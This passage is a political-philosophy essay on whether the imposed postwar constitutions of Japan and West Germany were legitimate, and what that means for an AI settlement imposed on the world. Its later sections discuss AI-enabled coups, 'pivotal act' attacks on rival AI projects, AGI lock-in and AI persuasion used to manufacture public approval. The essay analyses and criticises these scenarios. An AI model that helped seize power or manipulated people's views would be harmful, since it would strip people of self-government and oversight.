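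Walzer's distinction between the two countries is debatable. In a passage he quotes, an American scientific adviser says that millions of Chinese died during the Japanese invasion, and their families are unlikely to have thought it ordinary. But if Walzer is right, the argument works only for Germany, where foreigners wrote very little of the constitution. It fails for Japan, where they wrote most of it.

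The argument also has to apply to ordinary people. Discussing Hiroshima, Walzer asks how its residents could have forfeited their rights. They may have paid taxes for warships or prayed for their sons in the navy, but he doesn't think this made them liable to attack. However, a few years without self-government is a much lighter burden than death, and he is willing to spread lighter burdens widely. Walzer argues in *The Aftermath of War* that reparations are a collective punishment that falls, through taxes, on children and on people who opposed the war. He accepts this because the money goes to innocent people in the country that was attacked. One could defend a temporary occupation in the same way.

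Even so, the Allies were imposing terms on Germans who had done less than almost anyone to forfeit a say in their constitution. According to Preuss, the West German premiers who negotiated with the Allies in 1948 were largely returned exiles, former prisoners of the Nazis and people who had kept their distance from the regime.

The forfeiture Walzer describes is temporary, so it can justify an occupation that ended in 1952 or 1955, but not the authority of a constitution today. Someone born in Osaka in 1990 lives under the text of 1946 and had nothing to do with the war. Forfeiture also doesn't determine what the occupier should write. Disarming Japan was obviously connected to Japanese aggression, but equality in marriage, which the Americans also put into the constitution, had very little to do with it.

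### Giving people the power to choose

A second defense is that the imposition served self-government and so did not violate it. Germans under Hitler could not choose their government, and most Japanese had little power over theirs. The Allies left both peoples with elections, free speech and a way to change the constitution.

Walzer came to regard Japan's constitution as "a legitimate imposition" because it created a democracy and allowed for its own amendment. In a 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, he discusses Article 24, the clause on equality in marriage, which some Japanese conservatives wanted to repeal. He thinks the possibility of repeal vindicates the Americans, since the Japanese can now argue about relations between men and women and adopt whatever a majority will support. A majority would not be enough, however, because a repeal would also need two-thirds of each house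 of the Diet.

Walzer thinks the United States should never have demanded Japan's unconditional surrender. But he judges what happens after a war separately from the war itself, and says that an unjust war can lead to a just outcome. He can therefore consistently say that the Americans should not have put themselves in charge of Japan and that, once in charge, they did right to leave a democracy behind. This reasoning can justify only the conduct of an occupier already in charge.

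The argument looks circular because, if the authority to choose institutions belongs to a people, outsiders who choose democratic institutions for them have already used that authority. John Stuart Mill thought a people could be self-determining even if it struggled for free institutions and failed, but not if a neighbor installed those institutions. The Christian Century quotes Walzer making the same point in 1977 and suggests that his later willingness to deny some regimes moral legitimacy could undo it.

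Feldman faced this problem as an adviser in Iraq. In a talk, *What We Owe Iraq* (Feldman 2005), he said that for anyone who believes in democracy, whatever an occupier does before there is an elected government is "in some way illegitimate". In his view, it can be justified only by leading to self-government, and only if the occupier can bring democracy about and ordinary people would want it.

Feldman's second condition partly avoids the circularity, because what people wanted before the occupation does not depend on what the occupier later built. Germany had been a democracy until twelve years before the Allies arrived, and parties from its democratic period soon revived, so Walzer calls the result a restoration. In Japan, several groups had drafted liberal constitutions before the Americans did. However, wanting democracy is different from wanting a particular constitution. Foreign powers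 can also use a promise of future self-government to excuse decades of control, as the High Representative's three decades in Bosnia show.

### Imposed freedom and imposed equality

Preuss counts the removal of an unwanted ruler as liberation, so he thinks "imposed freedom" is a contradiction in terms. If people accept their ruler, removing him may give them new options, but it does so against their will or at least without their consent.

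Preuss considers the reply that people who have only known oppression may not realize what they are missing. Parents make children go to school for a similar reason, and few people think this wrongs the children. But Preuss does not extend this reasoning to constitutions, which presuppose a politically mature people.

His dilemma is most convincing if a people has a single will. In early 1946 the Japanese cabinet and much of the public wanted different things, and women had never voted in a national election, so the same constitution could free some Japanese while being an imposition on others.

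Feldman describes a tension between equality and autonomy. The people who already have political power may want to keep others subordinate and may resent foreigners who interfere. Outsiders abandon the excluded if they respect the majority's autonomy, but if they insist on equality, it may become an empty formality that everyone associates with foreign pressure.

Feldman mostly trusts local self-interest to resolve this, and he expects stable constitutional governments to become more equal over time. Tecimer cites Feldman's example of Iran, where women kept the vote after the 1979 revolution because they had been important to its success. But waiting can be terrible for the people left out. In his 2005 talk, Feldman also pointed to the American Constitutional Convention, where northern delegates accepted slavery in order to have a country at all. Leaving aside the moral harm, he calls the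 eighty years before the Civil War a pretty good accomplishment in constitutional terms, but enslaved people had to live with that harm.

Article 24 fits Feldman's theory, though it seems to be a counterexample because foreigners demanded equality and the clause has lasted. Japanese women got the vote at about the same time as the clause, so a large part of the new electorate had a personal interest in keeping it. Outsiders may do better at imposing equality when they also give political power to the people who gain from it.

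### Keeping a constitution one could have changed

The third argument depends on what people did once they were free:

1. After the occupations, the Japanese and West Germans could lawfully change or replace their constitutions.
2. They had enough freedom and information to decide whether to do so.
3. They kept them.
4. So both constitutions now rule with the people's consent, whatever their origin.

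Preuss notes that no political force demanded a new constitution when West Germany became sovereign in 1955, and that the great majority of Germans now consider the Basic Law legitimate. He concludes that the process of making a constitution seems to have mattered less than the theory of constituent power implies. His claim that only marginal groups invoked constituent power in 1990 is too dismissive, since part of the SPD also wanted a new constitution.

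One objection is that people learn to approve of the constitution they grow up under, so Germans might well approve of a different but equally decent one if the Allies had imposed that instead. But this is true of every old constitution, including those that people wrote for themselves. It matters more whether people could hear criticism of their constitution and whether they still approve of it after learning where it came from. Germans whom pollsters reminded of the Allies' role still mostly wanted to keep the Basic Law. Growing up under a constitution also doesn't guarantee approval, since East Germany failed to teach its citizens to love theirs in forty years.

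The options that people never got to consider are a harder problem. Saunders (2020), in *Constitutionalism as Postwar International Law*, argues that the occupations moved away from breaking up large companies and toward managed constitutional change and economic growth. In her view, lawyers who cite Germany and Japan as precedents have inherited a habit of treating constitutions as technical and separate from a society's economic choices. The suspension of Hesse's clause on socializing industry temporarily closed off one such choice. The Basic Law let later governments legislate on the ownership of industry, so West Germans could have voted for nationalization, but they mostly did not.

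When the threshold for amendment is high, it is hard to tell from a lack of amendments whether people accept a constitution. Japan's would remain unamended even if 309 members of the lower house wanted the same change, one short of the number required. How people use a constitution is better evidence of acceptance than its survival. Germans have amended theirs dozens of times, and East German voters backed parties that promised to bring East Germany under it. The evidence from Japan is weaker, though voters there have had decades to make revision a priority and have not done so.

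A good result does not prove that an act was permissible. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient who has refused, and she is later grateful because the operation saved her life. She may forgive him, but he still had no right to operate. He would have a much better defense if she had been unconscious and he had good reason to think she would agree. That defense would rest on what he knew at the time, and her gratitude would only help confirm his judgment.

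Germany in 1945 was closer to an unconscious patient, who can neither consent nor refuse. Preuss describes the nation as "momentarily incapacitated". By 1948, however, the premiers could speak for the western states, and they objected to parts of the Allied plan. Japan had a functioning government that refused its consent, and the public was not consulted.

One person also can't be grateful on another's behalf. If a man was sixty in 1947 and resented Japan's constitution until he died, his granddaughter can't endorse it for him. Later endorsement can give a constitution authority over the people who endorse it, but it can't settle the complaints of people who died before seeing its benefits.

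### The law in 1945 and the law today

The Hague Regulations protect existing laws because an occupier holds the territory only until a legitimate government returns. After Germany's surrender, Allied lawyers argued that no such government remained. They relied on *debellatio*, the complete defeat of an enemy state, which had traditionally allowed the victor to annex it. Fox (2012), in *Transformative occupation and the unilateralist impulse*, quotes the British lawyer Robert Jennings, who reasoned in 1946 that because the Allies could have annexed Germany, they could also take all the powers of an owner without annexing it.

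An extract from the Nuremberg trials, published by the Mazal Library, similarly holds that the Hague rules bound the Allies until May 7, 1945, and that Germany's subjugation then changed the legal character of the occupation. This was awkward because German defendants had used the same doctrine to excuse their conduct in the countries Germany had conquered. The main tribunal avoided deciding whether the doctrine could apply to those countries.

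Japan fits the doctrine less well, since its emperor, cabinet and parliament were all still working. The Allies could instead cite Japan's acceptance of the Potsdam Declaration. But they had also promised the Japanese a free choice of government, which is hard to reconcile with Whitney's visit in February 1946. The legal case for imposition was therefore probably weaker in Japan, where the Allies intervened more.

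Neither case would be much of a legal precedent today. The United Nations Charter restricts the use of force and treats states as equals, so an argument that starts from a right to annex no longer works. In 1949, during the drafting of the Fourth Geneva Convention, the United States proposed wording that Fox thinks would have approved its actions in Germany and Japan. The Soviet Union, Norway, Romania and Mexico opposed it, and the final text kept the old limits. Britain's military manual still cited Jennings in 1958 but no longer did in its 2004 edition. Self-determination also became a firmer right. Preuss thinks that by today's standard the Basic Law was "certainly imposed", though this was lawful at the time and Germans did not have to live under rules they rejected.

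The question arose again in Iraq, where the occupation authority enacted close to a hundred laws, on subjects from bankruptcy to the trial of Saddam Hussein. The American government said these were necessary for public order and would last until a legitimate Iraqi government changed them. But as Feldman pointed out in January 2005, the interim government had no legislature to change them, which he said was deliberate. He thought American practice was already making the standard textbooks on occupation obsolete.

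Fox disagrees. He counts nineteen occupations by individual states or coalitions since 1945, and finds that the occupier carried out thorough liberal democratic reform in only four: Germany, Japan, Austria and Iraq. Iraq, the only recent case, is not enough to overturn a rule, especially one that Britain's own attorney general cited in March 2003 when he warned that wide-ranging reforms there would be unlawful.

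Some lawyers think the rule is out of date. Adam Roberts, in *Transformative Military Occupation* (2006), asks whether rules more than a century old suit an occupier whose purpose is to create a more democratic and peaceful state. He says the law was written for a bad occupier in a good country, while some people now imagine a good occupier in a bad one. Fox answers that no single state should be allowed to decide that it is the good occupier. Since the end of the Cold War, the UN Security Council has regularly authorized the rebuilding of governments after conflicts, so there is a lawful way to do this.

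UN Security Council authorization is unreliable because any permanent member can veto a resolution. Walzer doubts that the UN would have approved India's invasion of East Pakistan or Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, both of which stopped mass killing. But even when an emergency justifies sending an army without approval, there is usually time to seek approval for a permanent constitution, including from the people who will live under it.

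### Permissible then, legitimate now, repeatable

The Allies probably acted permissibly in western Germany. Somebody had to create a government, and the Allies mostly let Germans do it, under a text that Germans could later replace.

In Japan the content of the reforms is easier to defend than the method. None of the three arguments justifies MacArthur in hiding the draft's authorship from voters or keeping the newly elected Diet from writing its own draft. His best excuse is the fear that the Far Eastern Commission would impose something worse.

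Both constitutions nevertheless have a good claim to authority today. They protect equal rights, and people can freely criticize them and try to replace them. This should satisfy someone who bases legitimacy on just content and, with more doubt about Japan, someone who bases it on continuing consent. The claim does not depend on a legitimate origin. Few people, for example, think that English institutions lack authority because the Normans conquered England.

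Repeating the imposition is much harder to justify, because an imposer has to defend it before people have had decades to endorse it freely. The imposer can argue only that people can reasonably be expected to approve later, and for most countries the record of past occupations does not support that expectation.

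## Whether these conditions could hold for an AI settlement

Nobody has imposed an AI settlement on the world, but researchers have described two ways it could happen. One company or government could get far enough ahead to set the rules alone, or a few powerful countries could agree on rules and make everyone else follow them.

### One winner sets the rules

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lays out the argument that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could set the rules alone. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would decide whose instructions its AGI follows. If the AGI then sped up AI research enough, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army and disarm its rivals. The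 project might choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government to reach this position, because the company's own government could take it over first.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines that kind of takeover in the United States. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of materials and services and compel companies to accept defense contracts. Using it for a single government project might effectively ban training the most advanced models anywhere else.

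A small group could also seize control of the leading country. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and MacArthur governed Japan through Japanese civil servants. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of these people. If the country were far enough ahead, the coup's leaders could then take control of the rest of the world.

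Some people in AI safety have wanted the first AGI team to act alone and use its AGI to shut down all other projects, perhaps by hacking them or destroying their chips. They call this a "pivotal act" and argue that otherwise one of those projects will eventually build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the team could instead show outsiders what its systems can do and help governments regulate the other projects. A company that plans to attack its rivals also gives them a reason to hurry. Governments may still want a way to stop a runaway project in an emergency, but they don't have to leave that decision to one of the competitors.

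### A few powers bind the rest

The case for binding every country would apply to any sufficiently dangerous technology. If a small group could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country that failed to police such groups would endanger all the others. A strong global authority could require safeguards everywhere. But if people with a bad ideology took control of it, there might be no independent country left to try something better.

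The most concrete proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. Nine countries would found a joint AGI project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join or stay out, but either way they would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Nonmembers that ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

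The founders are the countries that would impose the settlement. They would include Japan and Germany, and together they have less than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought concedes that such a small group is "unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks the alternative may be a single country making all the decisions.

Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other eight founders 15 percent between them, and everyone else at most 33 percent. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, would need two-thirds, or about 66.7 percent. The founders together would have:

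52% + 15% = 67%

The founders could therefore amend the treaty even if every other country voted no. Companies could buy some of the remaining shares but would get no votes, which would further increase the founders' voting power.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a global democracy. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. It also argues that replacing one ruler with a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people adds far more moral diversity than then expanding the coalition to represent all eight billion.

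The polling argument would also have counted against the West Germans, many of whom still thought well of National Socialism while their politicians were writing the Basic Law. The argument about diversity may be right, but it is not a reply to someone who objects to being ruled without a vote.

Few writers on either route appeal to postwar Japan or Germany. Researchers often compare an international AGI project to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, the organization that built the first global satellite communications network, is a better model because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill, a philosopher, compares the task to the US Constitutional Convention,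 which settled on a decision-making process more than a particular outcome. But countries joined Intelsat voluntarily, so it offers little guidance on how to treat countries that never agreed. Japan and West Germany are closer precedents on that point, though they may be poor models in other ways.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The closest thing to a real process for reaching an AI settlement is a series of talks between the United States and China. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held an AI dialogue in September, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. China was meanwhile courting other countries with open-source AI.

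When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two sides announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese government still called it AI in its announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

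Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

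None of this binds other countries, and nothing announced so far limits the size of the models that the United States and China can train, so it is a long way from an AI settlement. But the two countries are the best placed to impose one together, and they are holding talks without other countries.

### An inspection agreement as an example

Suppose the talks went much further. The United States and China agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size without permission from both, and that their inspectors may enter any large data center in the world. A country that refuses can no longer buy advanced chips. India, which has its own data centers, courts and elections, took no part in the negotiations. The nine conditions from the postwar cases would apply to it roughly as follows:

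| Condition | India under the inspection agreement |
|---|---|
| Old regime totally defeated | No. India's government is intact and answers to its own voters. |
| Working state and constitutional experience | Yes, though Indians could also use their courts and elections to resist. |
| Outside threat that makes the imposer an ally | Only if Indians fear dangerous AI more than they fear the inspectors. |
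| Time for a new generation | Perhaps, but the rules may change long before then. |
| Rising prosperity | Possible, if Indians get a visible share of the gains from AI. |
| Rivals with something to lose | Only if access to foreign chips and models is worth more than an independent program. |
| Local hands in the drafting | None, unless the two powers leave some of the rules to India. |
| Real handover of power | None planned. |
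| Text that people can change | Only the United States and China can change it. |

Working state institutions helped the imposed constitutions take hold in Japan and West Germany, where defeat had left nobody able to refuse the Allies. India has suffered no such defeat, so its state institutions could instead organize opposition to an imposed AI settlement.

The outside threat is also a less reliable source of support than it was in 1949. A serious AI accident might make inspectors welcome, much as the Soviet threat made American troops welcome in Berlin. But many of the most advanced models come from American and Chinese companies, so Indians might ask why the inspectors were not at home inspecting those companies. India also has a disputed border with China, and some Indians would see a Chinese inspector as a threat.

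Made-up numbers can show whether India would have enough to lose. Suppose that complying is worth 5 points, because India keeps its access to foreign models and chips. A secret program of its own would be worth 8 points if nobody found it and nothing if inspectors did. If *q* is the chance that they find it, India can expect this from cheating:

8(1 − *q*)

Cheating is worth more than the 5 points from complying whenever inspectors have less than a 37.5 percent chance of finding the program. If a share of the profits from AI raised the value of complying to 7 points, a 12.5 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. The two powers could therefore rely much less on inspection if they shared the profits.

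Even so, India would be complying partly because two stronger countries were watching. The United States and China would enforce the settlement on everyone else, but no higher authority could make them keep their promises to each other, so the bargain between them would have to be self-enforcing. If they fell out, each might offer other countries exemptions in return for support, and governments could learn to seek those favors as Cuban factions once sought American intervention.

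### Where the comparison breaks down

The Allies could argue that Germany and Japan had forfeited self-government by attacking other countries. Most countries bound by an AI settlement would not have attacked anyone, so that argument could not plausibly apply to them. A limit on dangerous training could rest instead on other people's right to be safe from it, but this would support only rules that reduce the danger. It might justify inspecting an Indian data center, but it would hardly justify giving the United States 52 percent of the votes.

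MacArthur's staff could also go home to a country with a different constitution. Officials who drafted a worldwide AI settlement would have no country outside it to return to. One advantage is that they might have to live under their own rules. But their countries would still compete with the ones they inspected, and what their inspectors learned could help companies at home.

Forethought tries to protect the weaker founders of its proposed project from the strongest. Leaders in every founding country could switch off the project's data centers. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, and divide them among the founders so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. Nonmembers would get a share of the profits and a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they could not switch off the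 data centers.

Enforcement may also never end. The survival of Japan's constitution became much better evidence of acceptance after 1952, when the occupiers could no longer overrule the Japanese. Protesters also had enough power to help bring down Prime Minister Kishi in 1960. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working if AI systems could replace the people who took part. The coup's leaders might then stay in power indefinitely by having AI preserve and pursue their goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that institutions run by AGI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. A settlement could then outlast every constitution in history without anyone learning whether people would have kept it by choice. Bosnia already has a small version of this problem, since its foreign supervisors have never left.

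Acceptance also takes time. West Germans needed about fifteen years to reach near-unanimous support for democracy, and AI rules may have to change much faster. Suppose, to use made-up numbers again, that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A cap that started at 10²⁷ operations would have to keep falling to hold that ability out of reach. After fifteen years it would be:

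10²⁷ / 2¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²²

Inspectors who had begun with a few giant data centers would by then need access to many smaller ones. People might come to accept the first cap and still object to each new intrusion. Forethought wrote in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. If they are right, a settlement could determine who controls such systems before people have had time to make up their minds about it.

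### Approval that AI could produce

If later approval is supposed to justify an imposed settlement, the imposer has a reason to produce that approval, and AI may be very good at producing it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, had an AI or a human try to persuade them by text, typically for about fourteen minutes, and then asked again. The AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, though the debaters had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours on average. Among people who had started out opposed, 48 percent ended up in support after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

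If 40 percent of voters supported an AI settlement and every opponent had one such conversation, support would become:

40% + 0.48 × 60% = 68.8%

This is probably too high for a real campaign, because many opponents would refuse to talk, would hear from the other side, or would later change their minds back. But it would turn a clear defeat into a two-to-one victory.

An AI can persuade people without manipulating them. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it can supply quickly. When they limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Someone who changes her mind because she has learned more facts may have good reason to, if those facts are true.

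The danger is greater if the countries behind the settlement also control the only powerful models. SCAP had to censor newspapers to keep its role in writing Japan's constitution out of the debate, but a government with a monopoly on advanced AI might win the argument without silencing anyone. A later vote would be better evidence of acceptance if opponents could use equally good models. Voters should also be reminded who wrote the rules, as Germans were by Allensbach's interviewers in 2019.

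### Design features that could carry over

West Germany's premiers insisted that the Basic Law was provisional, and Forethought wants an AGI treaty to be provisional too. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and their temporary status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years and took another four. The draft AGI treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This deadline improves on Article 146 of the Basic Law, which set none.

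However, if Forethought's argument about world government is right, the founders might be unbeatable well before those five years end. Everyone else would then negotiate the permanent terms when they had the least bargaining power. It would be safer to agree on most of those terms before AGI arrives.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a related argument for settling some things early. Two countries with equal chances of dominating AI might both agree now to share the gains, but once one has won, it has little reason to share. The agreement protects the loser only if the winner can't reopen it. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests limits on such deals. The parties would have to show that they understood what they were signing, they could stake only part of their future resources, and deals that were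 clearly mistaken when made could be cancelled.

This suggests that some parts of a settlement should last longer than others. The guarantees to weaker countries, such as a share of the profits and protection from attack, should be permanent, while the founders' extra votes should expire. If the deadline passed without a new agreement, the safety rules could stay in force without those votes. This would avoid the flaw in Iraq's interim law, which gave groups that liked it a reason to block its replacement.

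India could take over the inspections in stages, roughly as West Germany regained its powers between 1949 and 1955. Indian inspectors might first accompany the foreign ones, then do the work themselves with foreign observers. Finally, India would get a vote on the cap. This last step should not depend on conditions that one party can block, the way the closing of the High Representative's office in Bosnia does. Fixed dates also have a problem, since a country could wait for the inspectors to leave and then start a secret program.

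The Frankfurt Documents are a reasonable model for dividing the drafting. The United States and China could set a cap and a minimum standard for inspections in a few pages. Each country would then write its own law on who carries out the inspections, how they protect trade secrets and which court hears complaints. The two powers should publish the whole standard at the start, unlike the Allies, who kept their more detailed requirements for the Basic Law secret until the drafting was well under way.

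The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* goes further and warns that governance of AGI "will fail" if only a small circle of experts and powerful states designs it. The organization runs expert surveys and large online discussions to bring in more people. Japan is a counterexample to such a general claim, since a small circle designed its constitution. But the Japanese public already wanted much of what the drafters wrote, and people drafting a worldwide settlement could not count on similar support.

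Vetoes would give weaker countries some protection after the treaty took effect. Under Forethought's voting rules, the countries outside the founding group could together block an amendment if they had 34 percent of the votes instead of 33, provided that companies did not buy any of their shares. Broad vetoes have done a lot of damage in Bosnia, so it would be better to limit vetoes to new burdens and changes in who holds power. Even these limited vetoes could block a lower cap, which is a new burden and may be necessary for safety.

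Easy amendment worked in West Germany because the large parties had to agree and an independent court could enforce the result. In an AI treaty, easy amendment could let the strongest members rewrite the terms. Forethought's draft does badly on Contiades and Fotiadou's test, since an amendment could fail even if everyone outside the founding group voted for it. A better amendment rule would make it easy to drop inspections that had proved unnecessary and hard to give the founders new privileges.

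### Whether to rely on the precedent

A defender of an imposed AI settlement who cites Japan and West Germany could begin by arguing that time is short. If one company or government will otherwise decide everything, an agreement among several powers that protects outsiders may be the best option available. MacArthur's supporters can similarly defend his constitution as better than the one the Far Eastern Commission might have imposed. The two postwar constitutions also show that people can come to support rules they had little part in making, if they are treated well under the rules and are free to change them.

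The West German case supports the precedent, because the Allies' disagreements led them to leave the Germans a good deal of freedom. The Allies also gave way on several of their demands and had little regret about it later. The United States and China are more serious rivals than the Western Allies were, and neither would want the other to have much power over other countries. An agreement between them might therefore leave those countries more freedom than either would if it acted alone.

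The case against relying on the precedent is stronger, at least for anyone deciding now whether to impose a settlement. Japan and West Germany had favorable conditions that the Allies mostly did not create. A worldwide settlement would also cover countries more like Bosnia and Afghanistan, where imposed or foreign-backed constitutions did much worse. When an occupation fails, other countries are still free to try something else, which might not be true if a worldwide settlement failed.

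The two postwar constitutions now have the approval of people who could criticize them and try to replace them after the occupiers gave up control. Advanced AI could make an imposed settlement easy to enforce and its critics easy to out-argue, so later approval would be weaker evidence of legitimacy. The leader of an AI-enabled coup could also cite Japan and predict that people would approve in twenty years, as could anyone else who wanted to impose a settlement.
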